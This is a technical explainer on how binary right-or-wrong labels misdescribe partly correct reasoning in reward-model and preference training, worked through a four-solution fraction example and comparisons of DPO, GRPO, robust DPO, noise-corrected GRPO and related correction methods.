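# Binary labels on partly correct reasoning: label noise in reward models and preference data, and graded feedback as a remedy

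## How a right-or-wrong label misdescribes a partly correct solution

Label noise is a mismatch between the labels in a training set and the facts they should record. Developers often train language models that reason step by step on right-or-wrong labels, but many solutions to hard problems are only partly correct. One solution may reach the right answer through an invalid step, while another is sound for a page and then makes an error in the last line. A right-or-wrong label groups the first with good solutions and the second with hopeless ones, and the model then learns from that grouping.

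Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some treat labels that don't fit partly correct solutions as errors and correct for them statistically. Some replace the binary label with graded feedback, which has more than two ordered values, such as 0 to 7 points. Others label each step separately. Some keep the binary label because it takes few resources to produce and is hard for a model to exploit.

Labelling solutions by their final answer goes back at least to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which trained models to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. It labelled each training solution "based solely on whether they reach the correct final answer", and acknowledged in the next sentence that some solutions would reach it through flawed reasoning.

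### Terms and losses

A reasoning trace is the written steps that a model produces on the way to its final answer. An outcome label is a binary label that depends only on whether that final answer is right, whatever the steps look like. The program or model that assigns the label is the verifier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the corresponding reward as

$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\},$$

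where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the model's output, and the value is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The textbook adds that such a reward gives no account of which step caused the success or the failure.

*HSRM* (2026) describes a typical procedure for checking a solution's final answer without examining the steps. A script searches the text for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "the answer is", then for looser statements, and if those fail it takes the last number in the text. If the answer is in a form that simple rules handle badly, such as a fraction or a square root, a language model then decides whether it equals the reference.

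A policy is the language model under training, seen as a distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over outputs $y$ given a prompt $x$. A reward model learns to score outputs, and developers can use its scores to pick the best of several outputs or to train a policy. A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, with one marked as better. Labels enter training through four formulas.

The pointwise cross-entropy loss trains a reward model on one labelled solution at a time:

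$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[r\log p+(1-r)\log(1-p)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the label and $p$ is the reward model's estimated probability that the solution is correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a common variant that copies the label onto every token (a word or piece of a word) in the solution and averages the loss over those tokens.

The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference between two scores into a probability that one output beats the other, which lets developers train a reward model on comparisons alone:

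$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. That probability depends only on the difference between the pair's two scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the loss.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived its loss by putting the policy's own probabilities where the scores used to be:

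$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big),\qquad h(y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred output, $y_l$ is the other output, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move away from that copy.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a method of reinforcement learning from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy produces a group of outputs, called rollouts, for the same problem, and each rollout gets a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

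$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s},$$

where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This number sets the direction and strength of the update: training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage.

### One sum, four solutions

Take the sum 16/64 + 1/3, which equals 7/12, and four attempts at it.

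- A divides the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 to get 1/4, rewrites the sum as 3/12 + 4/12, and answers 7/12.
- B does exactly the same up to 3/12 + 4/12, and then answers 8/12.
- C adds the tops and adds the bottoms, and answers 17/67.
- D strikes out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which happens to leave 1/4, then continues like A and answers 7/12.

Both bad methods come from *But I Got the Right Answer* (Worth, 2004), a mathematics professor's collection of student errors that sometimes give the right answer. C's method turns up regularly in Worth's algebra classes, but Worth had never seen a student use D's.

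Suppose a grader gives A 7 points out of 7, B 6, C 0 and D 2. D earns its points for an addition that is valid but not enough to solve the problem. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a flawed positive as a solution whose final answer matches the reference but which has at least one logically invalid step. D fits that definition. B is a near miss, a trace with mostly valid reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

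| Solution | Final answer | Grade | Outcome label | Advantage from outcome labels | Advantage from grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/12 | 7 | 1 | +1 | +1.14 |
| B | 8/12 | 6 | 0 | −1 | +0.79 |
| C | 17/67 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.31 |
| D | 7/12 | 2 | 1 | +1 | −0.61 |

If a reward model gives B a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy loss under the outcome label of 0 is 2.30. The formula also allows $r$ to take values between 0 and 1. With $r$ set to the grade, 6/7, the loss is 0.42, close to the minimum possible loss of 0.41. Training on the outcome label therefore heavily penalizes an estimate that is nearly perfect under the grade.

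In the variant that labels every token, identical steps can get opposite labels. A and B are the same until the last sum, so their shared opening is labeled 1 in A and 0 in B. If a model learns from only those two solutions, its best estimate for the opening is one half. That is a sensible forecast of whether the solution will reach the right answer, but it is far too low as a judgment of the steps so far, since all of them are valid.

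When *DeepSeekMath* compared training methods, it sorted the outputs for DPO by whether their answers were correct. Pairing each solution labeled 1 with each labeled 0 gives four preference pairs here: A over B, A over C, D over B and D over C. Three agree with the grades, but D over B ranks a 2-point solution above a 6-point one.

Two of the six possible comparisons are missing: A against D and B against C. Swapping A and D throughout the four pairs leaves the set of pairs unchanged, so a Bradley–Terry fit to these labels cannot distinguish the sound solution from the flawed positive. The same is true of the near miss and the hopeless attempt. Even the correctly ordered pairs lose information, because the loss treats A over B, a gap of one point, the same way as A over C, a gap of seven.

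The inverted pair does more harm to a model that correctly ranks B above D than to one that already has the order wrong. Suppose a reward model scores B above D by 2. Its loss would be 0.13 if the pair were recorded as B over D, but is 2.13 with D over B. DPO behaves the same way. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update raises the likelihood of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, with a weight that grows as the policy's implicit ranking departs from the recorded one. With an implicit gap of 2, the weight on this mistaken update is 0.88 if the policy correctly favours B, but only 0.12 if it already favours D.

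The effect is clearest in GRPO, where the outcome rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, giving advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The grades have a mean of 3.75 and a standard deviation of about 2.86. With grades, A's advantage stays positive and C's stays negative, but B's becomes positive and D's becomes negative. Training on outcome labels therefore makes D's digit-cancelling more likely and B's nearly perfect solution less likely, while training on grades does the opposite.

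Dividing all the grades by 7 would not change the advantages, because the formula removes the scale. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate does depend on the convention for the standard deviation. The figures above use a standard deviation that divides by the number of rollouts, and dividing by one fewer would shrink all the advantages by about 13 percent without changing their signs. D's advantage stays negative for any whole-number grade up to 4, but it would turn positive if a generous grader gave D 5 points for the right answer and the valid addition.

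The make-up of the group matters more. If C and D are replaced with two more copies of A, the group has three perfect solutions and one near miss, B. The outcome rewards are then 1, 1, 1, 0, and B's advantage is −1.73. The grades are 7, 7, 7, 6, and B's advantage is again −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a one-point gap as large as the gap between right and wrong. Lambert describes a variant that omits this division. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, B's advantage would then be −0.75 under outcome labels and about −0.11 under grades. The effect of graded feedback in GRPO therefore depends on the normalization as well as the grader.

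Since the advantage is the same for every token, every step in a solution gets the same score, whether or not the step is valid. B's valid reduction of 16/64 gets the same −1 as its faulty last line, and D's invalid step of striking out the sixes gets the same +1 as its valid addition. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found such mismatches in a sample of 1,000 solutions, counting 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions as wrong and 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions as right.

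### Three faults that go by the name of noise

When people complain of noisy labels on reasoning, they may mean that a label is wrong, that it hides a difference between solutions, or that graders set different standards for passing. These problems have different causes, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

A label is wrong when it does not match the verifier's own standard. Suppose that a fifth solution skips the reduction, works over a common denominator of 192, and answers 112/192, which equals 7/12. If the standard is a correct value but the verifier compares strings, the solution wrongly gets a 0. The flip rate is the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of the correct one, and it can differ by direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) keeps separate rates for false positives, where a wrong response gets a 1, and false negatives, where a right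 response gets a 0. Errors can be overwhelmingly in one direction. When *HSRM* rechecked about 255,000 solutions with a language model, 7,650 of the 7,788 labels that changed went from incorrect to correct. Better checking fixes such errors, and if it is too expensive, a known flip rate at least allows a correction.

The outcome labels on A, B, C and D are all accurate, because A and D answered 7/12 and B and C did not. But two values can't represent four grades, so the labels lose the difference between 7 points and 2 for the two solutions with the right answer, and between 6 points and none for the two with a wrong one. Checking the labels more carefully can't recover these differences. In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) make this point about real responses, which vary widely in quality both among those with a right answer and among those with a wrong one.

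*Physics-R1* (2026), a project on physics olympiad problems, puts the loss in GRPO's terms. If a share $p$ of the rollouts in a group is correct, a binary reward yields exactly two advantages,

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\quad\text{for the correct ones and}\quad\frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\quad\text{for the rest}.$$

With $p$ at one half, these are +1 and −1, as in the table. *Physics-R1* does not regard this as a defect and recommends the binary reward. The case against it is clearest when $p$ is 0. If a group consists of two copies of B and two of C, every outcome reward is 0, no rollout scores above the mean, and the group gives the policy no training signal. Grades would give each B an advantage of +1 and each C an advantage of −1. Gupta and Joshi note that groups with a single shared reward are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes, and that some training recipes discard them.

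Graders who agree on every grade in the table can still set different pass marks for calling a solution "right". A strict grader might require all 7 points, a lenient one 6, to allow for a slip, and a very lenient one only 2.

| Labelling | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Strict, 7 points | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient, 6 points | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Very lenient, 2 points | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

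Under strict marking, A gets a GRPO advantage of +1.73, and B, C and D each get −0.58. Under lenient marking, A and B each get +1, and C and D each get −1. The switch to lenient marking therefore trains the model to imitate B instead of avoiding it, even though no one's judgment of B's quality has changed.

The three binary labellings produce different preference data from solutions B and D. Outcome labels make a pair with D as the better solution, lenient labels make a pair with B as the better one, and strict labels make no pair.

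If half the graders are strict and half are lenient, B gets a 1 half the time, while A always gets a 1 and C and D always get a 0. The graders disagree only on solutions whose grade lies between the strict and lenient pass marks. An analyst who saw only the labels might mistake this disagreement for random error. Simple statistical corrections assume random error, but an error is random in Gupta and Joshi's sense only if, given the correct label, it does not depend on the problem or the response. This error depends almost entirely on them.

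Real graders differ in this way. A colleague told Worth about a mathematics instructor who would give full credit even for cancelling the sixes, because "the answer is right". At the other extreme, Ding and colleagues found that many models used as judges flag too many solutions as flawed, often over trifles such as an unsimplified fraction. Such a judge would fail the 112/192 solution, while the lenient instructor might pass it.

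The pass mark can also depend on how checking software is configured. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all equivalent to the reference. If equivalence is the standard, every rejection is a wrong label. To a developer who changes the configuration between two training runs, the difference looks more like a change in the pass mark. The two faults are hard to tell apart when nobody has written the standard down. If the problem had asked for a fraction in lowest terms, for example, rejecting the answer 112/192 would have been correct.

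A pass mark on the grades can create ties, but it can never put a solution with fewer points above one with more. The outcome label does, because it passes D, which has 2 points, and fails B, which has 6. No pass mark can reproduce the outcome label's row in the table, since any mark low enough to pass D also passes B. The outcome label therefore measures something different from the grade rather than a rougher version of it, though the two agree on A and C.

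### Wrong by what standard

Whether the labels on B and D are errors therefore depends on what they should measure. If they should measure the final answer, D's label of 1 and B's label of 0 are both correct, and D over B is a valid preference pair. If they should measure whether every step is valid, D's label is a false positive, but B's is still correct because 3 + 4 is not 8. Neither solution meets that standard, so the two should not form a preference pair. B should be preferred to D only if the labels should measure the overall quality of the reasoning, with credit for a nearly correct solution.

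Gupta and Joshi make this point when they define their terms. The reward that a designer intends is usually final-answer correctness, and they call this "already a choice". Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, also tie correctness to a particular version of a particular verifier, so a claim about correct data should name the extraction rule, the verifier's version and its known failures. By that standard, "a third of the labels are noisy" is incomplete unless it specifies what the labels are noisy with respect to. Such omissions probably explain some, but not all, of the apparent conflict between measurements of label noise. Ding and colleagues found that 20 to 40% of correct rollouts were flawed positives, whereas *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that answer and reasoning hardly ever disagreed on MATH-500, a set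 of mathematics problems.

Some researchers who object to outcome labels still want D ranked above B. Xie and colleagues give each token a reward of 2 in a right-answer solution and 0 in a wrong-answer solution, then subtract 1 from any token in an invalid step. D's struck-out sixes would get +1 and the rest of D +2, while B's valid steps would get 0 and its last line −1. Even the lowest-scoring token in D therefore scores higher than any token in B, because the design is meant to prefer any solution with a right answer to any with a wrong one. If the penalty rises to 2, D's invalid step and B's valid steps tie at 0, which Xie and colleagues say confuses the model. Ding and colleagues give a detected flawed positive 0, between +1 for a sound solution and −1 for a wrong answer. Both designs keep D above B but also distinguish A from D, which a right-or-wrong label does not.

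The seven-point grades are based on a different judgment, that a valid argument with a slip at the end is worth more than a lucky answer. An examiner might well agree, though a customer who needs the number 7/12 might not.

One remedy is to grade the final answer and the reasoning separately. *RetroChessBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models reconstruct the history of a chess position and prove it, reports the correctness of the final answer, the status of the proof and the reward separately. A correct answer with an incomplete proof can earn less than the full reward. Sound deductions can earn partial credit, a reward above the minimum for a solution that is not fully correct, even when the final answer is wrong. The benchmark also fixes its pass mark in advance. Omitting the sign for check lowers the reward in certain tasks but never makes a verified game fail, while the order of the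 moves must be right wherever the task requires it. A benchmark can report these results separately, but GRPO in its basic form needs one number per rollout, so somebody has to decide how to combine the results for the answer and the proof.

Even a developer who cares only about answers has some reason to examine D more closely. Worth found that striking out a shared digit gives the right result for 89 of the 6,561 two-digit fractions without zeros, and 81 of those 89 are fractions equal to 1. The label of 1 accurately records the result for 16/64, but it is a poor guide to how the policy should treat the next fraction. An advantage of +1 on every token of D makes the policy more likely to use the trick there too. The trick will almost certainly fail on that fraction and earn a 0, though, so a policy trained on enough fractions may eventually unlearn it from outcome labels alone.

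## What label errors do to preference learning, and the case for correcting them statistically

Random label flips are a good place to start, because a developer can calculate their effect exactly and then reverse it. In this kind of error, a judge compares two solutions and prefers one, but a fixed share of the verdicts are reversed in the training set, whatever the solutions contain. Few real errors are this random, and errors about partly correct solutions are less random than most.

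### How random flips shrink a preference

Let $p$ be the probability that a judge prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$, and let $e$ be the flip rate. A label in favour of $y_1$ can arise in two ways: the judge prefers $y_1$ and the label survives, or the judge prefers $y_2$ and the label flips. The training set therefore favours $y_1$ with probability

$$\tilde p=p(1-e)+(1-p)e.$$

If the true preference probability is $p=0.9$ and labels are flipped at a rate of $e=0.2$, the labels show the preferred response winning with probability $p(1-e) + (1-p)e = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability of $q$ corresponds to a reward gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so a reward model that fits these labels learns a gap of 1.05 instead of the true 2.20.

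| True preference | True gap | Observed preference at 20% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |

Strong preferences lose the most. However lopsided the true preference, the learned gap can't exceed $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$, which is 1.39 here.

As long as $e$ is below one half, though, a higher $p$ always gives a higher $\tilde p$, so with unlimited data a reward model would still rank outputs correctly, but with less confidence. The noise affects DPO more directly, because the gap also determines how far the policy moves. With $\beta=1$, accurate labels would multiply the odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ by 9 relative to the starting model, while the noisy ones multiply them by only 2.8.

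*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the matching theorem for DPO. If the true preference probability is $P^*$ and the flip rate is $\eta$, the policy that minimizes the expected DPO loss has a preference probability of $P^*+(1-2P^*)\eta$. This differs from the clean solution by $2\eta\,|P^*-\tfrac12|$. In the example, the probability falls by 0.16, from 0.90 to 0.74.

Flipped labels also do damage because real training sets are finite, and a large model can memorize individual mislabeled pairs. DPO makes this worse by giving the largest updates to pairs whose labels the policy contradicts. When Liang and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in a dataset of Reddit summaries, DPO's second and third passes over the data generally left the model worse than the first pass had, which shrinkage alone wouldn't predict.

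### A loss that cancels the flips on average

One response is to keep the binary labels and adjust the loss to account for flipped ones. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) changes the loss so that, averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss on correct labels.

Write $x$ for the policy's implicit gap in favour of the recorded winner, so that the DPO loss is $\mathcal L(x)=-\log\sigma(x)$ and the loss for the opposite label is $\mathcal L(-x)$. Look for a mixture $a\,\mathcal L(x)+b\,\mathcal L(-x)$ with the right average. A label is correct with probability $1-e$ and reversed with probability $e$, so the average puts a total weight of $(1-e)a+eb$ on the loss for the correct order and $(1-e)b+ea$ on the loss for the wrong one. Setting the first to 1 and the second to 0 gives

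$$\hat{\mathcal L}(x)=\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal L(x)-e\,\mathcal L(-x)}{1-2e}.$$

At a flip rate of 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Applying them to the observed preference of 0.74 gives 1.33 × 0.74 − 0.33 × 0.26 = 0.90, the true preference, and the learned gap returns to 2.20.

The older remedy, label smoothing, uses the same two losses with weights of $1-e$ and $e$, here 0.8 and 0.2. Because a fifth of the labels are wrong, it trains the model to be only 80% sure of each. But the flips have already lowered the observed preference to 0.74, and smoothing lowers the target further, to 0.64. The gap then falls to 0.59. Smoothing can still stop a model from becoming very confident about any single pair, which gives some protection against memorizing mislabeled pairs.

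Because $\mathcal L(-x)=\mathcal L(x)+x$, the robust loss has a simpler form:

$$\hat{\mathcal L}(x)=\mathcal L(x)-\frac{e}{1-2e}\,x.$$

Robust DPO is thus ordinary DPO plus a constant bonus for widening the gap in every recorded pair, including the wrong ones. It works only because the correct pairs outnumber the wrong ones. For the near miss B and the flawed positive D from the sum 16/64 + 1/3, suppose that judges always prefer B, that 20% of labels flip, and that the policy already has an implicit gap of 2 in B's favour. The table shows how hard one pair pushes the policy towards its label, and the average push towards B.

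| Loss | Push if the label is right | Push if the label is flipped | Average push towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.12 | none | +0.12 |
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Label smoothing | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| Robust DPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | +0.12 |

Plain DPO now pushes the policy back towards D, because a gap of 2 is above the ceiling of 1.39. When the label is flipped, robust DPO pushes harder in the wrong direction than plain DPO does, but its average push is still exactly what clean labels would give.

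Correcting for label errors increases variance. Under the simplifying assumptions of Chowdhury and colleagues, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times at a flip rate $e$ of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. The bonus term also has no upper limit, so a model flexible enough to widen every recorded gap, right or wrong, can keep lowering the loss indefinitely. The proofs avoid this by bounding the model's parameters.

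In the first experiments, the correction worked almost perfectly. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, compared with 0.88 for DPO on the flipped labels and 0.83 for label smoothing. Smoothing did help when they trained a separate reward model instead. The final policy scored 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss. This was an easy test, however, because they flipped the labels at random and had first removed the close calls, pairs whose two reviews scored within 0.1 of each other.

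Results are mixed in less favorable settings. On the Reddit summaries, Liang and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred a trained Mistral model's summary to the dataset's own. With 20% of the preference labels flipped, robust DPO did slightly worse than plain DPO (54.4% against 56.8%), and with 40% flipped it did slightly better (52.6% against 49.6%). They attribute the mixed results to robust DPO's need for the exact flip rate, which nobody knows in practice. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the rate by cross-validation.

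### The same correction for noisy rewards

In reinforcement learning the label is a reward on one response instead of a comparison between two, and its errors can be lopsided. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, therefore use separate rates for false positives, $\rho^+$, and false negatives, $\rho^-$. On average the difference in reward between a right and a wrong response shrinks from 1 to $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. The corrected reward stretches it back:

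$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the recorded reward. With $\rho^+=0.1$ and $\rho^-=0.2$, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. Right responses then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they should.

In GRPO, this correction has no effect by itself, because the advantage formula cancels any shift or rescaling applied to all the rewards. Label flips do harm by distorting the standard deviation, and the harm varies with the difficulty of the problem. At the error rates above, GRPO keeps about 70% of its clean signal on a problem that the policy solves 50% of the time, but 56% on one that it solves 10% of the time and 47% on one that it solves 90% of the time. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

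The main experiments use Dr. GRPO, the variant that skips the division. In this variant, subtracting the mean removes $\rho^+$, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by the same constant, 1.43 at these rates. A developer could get the same effect by giving the reward more weight relative to the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

El Mansouri and colleagues ran 16 comparisons with artificial flips on two sets of mathematics problems, and the correction still improved accuracy in all of them. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 59.84% to 71.04% at the rates above. But the same model reached only 65.69% when trained on clean rewards, and a correction that merely removes bias shouldn't beat clean data. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. The extra weight on the reward is an equally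 plausible explanation.

The evidence for the full GRPO version is weaker. With a real reward model as the verifier, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.47% on GSM8K without correction, 72.82% with only the reward corrected, and 79.12% with the standard deviation corrected as well. According to the paper's algebra, the first two runs apply the same updates, so the 3.7-point difference between them looks like ordinary variation between runs. That difference is larger than the 2.7 points the full correction gained over no correction.

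To estimate the error rates of real reward models, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers in them. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39% of right answers and accepted only 2% of wrong ones. Altered answers are easy to produce, but they differ from the wrong answers a policy writes, and corrections can fail on those. Reinforcement learning can also sometimes tolerate flipped labels without correction.

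### Letting the error rate vary

Each of these corrections applies one error rate, or one pair of rates, to the whole dataset. El Mansouri and colleagues call this a simplification and leave finer rates to future work. Others have tried to identify which labels are wrong, or at least suspect.

Most of these methods look for labels that the partly trained model contradicts. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reduces the influence of pairs that are unlikely under the current policy, which avoids the need to estimate a flip rate. *ROPO* goes further and drops the 20% of pairs with the largest loss. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 uses the label as given, a weight of 0.5 ignores it, and a weight of 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the weight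 at exactly 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label.

Their October 2026 experiment is a good guide to how much random label flips harm training. They randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in a set of 19,852 comparisons of chatbot answers, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the set, and used a reward model to compare the results with those of DPO trained on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two are equally good.

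| Win rate against clean-label DPO (%) | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | not run | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | not run | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Robust DPO and label smoothing both received the true flip rate, so not knowing it can't explain their shortfalls. Smoothing did worse than no correction, as the shrinking gap would suggest. Robust DPO undid almost all of the damage at 10% flips but only about a third at 30%. This is roughly what we would expect, since it needs about six times as many pairs at a 30% flip rate and here it got no more than DPO did.

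At least some of the gain in the last two rows must come from something other than finding the artificially flipped labels. PLC-DPO, an earlier 2026 method, mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label. Luo and colleagues found that its corrections were spread evenly across pairs. With 20% of labels flipped, 20% of the correction fell on flipped pairs, as would happen by chance. Reliability weighting did roughly twice as well as chance, but it flagged only about 30% of the flips, along with 11 to 13% of the correct labels. Despite this difference, the two methods won equally often. Both also beat clean-label DPO when there were no artificial flips to correct. The additional gain may come from correcting errors already in the dataset or from a general reduction in overconfidence.

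Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, also from October 2026, approach the problem from the other side and pay for a few labels that they can trust. Their reward model learns from one labelled response at a time, and every response $x$ has its own two error rates, $\mu(x)$ for a good response marked bad and $\nu(x)$ for a bad one marked good. When the recorded label is 1, the corrected loss is

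$$\frac{(1-\nu(x))\,\ell_1-\mu(x)\,\ell_0}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)},$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the losses for labels of 1 and 0, and the formula for a recorded 0 swaps the roles. If both rates are equal and constant, these are the same weights as in robust DPO.

The noisy labels alone aren't enough to work out these error rates, since a response with a 70% chance of being labeled 1 may be a good response with many labeling errors or a middling one with few. Pan and colleagues therefore reserve 5% of the training data as clean labels. A second small model estimates error rates for the other 95%, and these rates are used to infer the true labels. Training adjusts the rates until similar responses have similar labels in the corrected and clean data.

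*CleanRM* tests its correction on three datasets of rated chatbot answers. The ratings are turned into binary labels, and some labels are then flipped at rates that depend on the response. On HelpSteer, the hardest of the three, a reward model trained on the flipped labels had an $R^2$ of −0.187, which is worse than predicting the average score for every response. The corrected model reached 0.343, and the best of 20 rival methods reached 0.291. Replacing the varying rates with one global rate, while keeping the rest of the method, lowered the $R^2$ to 0.100. If error rates vary with the response, much of the benefit of correction therefore depends on modelling that variation.

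Correcting the reward model also improved the policy trained with it. Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 on HarmBench, a safety test, after GRPO training with the corrected reward model, compared with 0.665 after training with the uncorrected one.

### Errors near the pass mark

Labels on partly correct solutions have this kind of variation, because the errors cluster around the pass mark. The four solutions to 16/64 + 1/3 show the effect of using a single error rate. Suppose again that strict and lenient graders, in equal numbers, differ only on the near miss B, and that the developer wants the strict standard. Every error is then a false positive on B, which is wrongly passed half the time. Averaged over the three solutions that should fail, the false positive rate is one sixth. With $\rho^+=1/6$ and $\rho^-=0$, the formula for corrected rewards leaves a recorded 1 unchanged and turns a recorded 0 into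 −0.2.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict standard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average recorded label | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected with one global rate | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Corrected with B's own rate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict standard, B and C should tie. The recorded labels put B ahead by 0.5, and the correction increases its lead to 0.6. A correction based on a global rate can only shift and stretch the labels, so it magnifies content-dependent errors along with everything else.

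A simulation by Luo and colleagues shows the same thing on a larger scale. They made the label flips depend on a feature of the outputs unrelated to the true preference, then measured the angle between the learned direction of preference and the true one. The angle was 0.591 for DPO and 0.592 for robust DPO, against 0.153 with correct labels. Robust DPO had corrected the magnitude of the learned preference but not its direction. Their own method reduced the angle only to 0.566.

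Using B's own error rate solves the problem in the table, which is the case for *CleanRM*. But that rate depends on who supplies the clean labels. B's mixed record would become a 0 with strict experts and a 1 with lenient ones, and the statistics give no basis for choosing between them. Either correction also discards useful information, because the average of B's mixed labels placed it between A and C, as the grades do.

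Individual label errors are hardest to find where they are most common. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the true reward gap $d$ between two outputs, and starts with even odds that the label was flipped, will misjudge whether it was flipped with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. That minimum is 10% for a gap of 2.20 but 40% for a 60–40 preference, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Liang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about sorting pairs by their DPO loss. With 30% flips and 60–40 preferences, a clean pair is guaranteed to have a lower loss than a flipped one only if the model's probabilities are already within 4 percentage points of their final values.

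A defender of binary labels might reply that errors on close calls don't matter much, since either verdict is nearly right. There is some evidence for this in Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. Their labels are unusual: each one records which of two preferences is the stronger, for example whether A beats C by more than A beats B. To imitate an annotator who struggles with close calls, they kept the correct label with probability

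$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m_s-m_w}{\tau}\right),$$

where $m_s$ and $m_w$ are the reward gaps of the stronger and weaker preference, and a higher temperature $\tau$ means more mistakes. At $\tau=1$, a difference of 0.5 between the gaps leads to a flip 38% of the time, and a difference of 4 less than 2% of the time.

Raising the temperature from 1 to 16 did no visible harm. Win rates against ordinary DPO stayed between 54 and 59%, and accuracy on held-out preferences rose by 2 to 4 points. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to this kind of noise and suggest that the flips act as a regularizer.

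At a temperature of 16, the formula flips 44% of the labels even when the gaps differ by 4, so the errors are no longer confined to close comparisons. A win rate that doesn't change under that much noise may not be a sensitive measure of label quality. Accuracy certainly isn't, since in a separate test one of the two variants became slightly more accurate when a random half of its labels were flipped, which leaves no information in them.

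The result also concerns labels of preference strength, which work differently from a pass mark. Misordering two preferences of about equal strength gives the model little false information. But an attempt that just misses a pass mark gets the same 0 as a hopeless one, and the loss doesn't account for how close it came.

### Distinctions that the label never recorded

So far, an error has meant a label that differs from the true binary label. The outcome labels on the four solutions are all accurate, so their flip rate is zero. With $e=0$, the robust loss reduces to the ordinary DPO loss, so the correction has no effect.

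If a developer wants the labels to follow the grades, one of the four preference pairs, D over B, is the wrong way round, which gives a flip rate of one in four. But correcting the loss for that rate puts weights of 1.5 and −0.5 on all four pairs, which pushes the policy towards D over B harder than before. Other data won't cancel out this error, because the outcome label favours the flawed positive whenever it is paired with a near miss. Methods that look for conflicting labels won't find it either, because these labels are perfectly consistent with each other.

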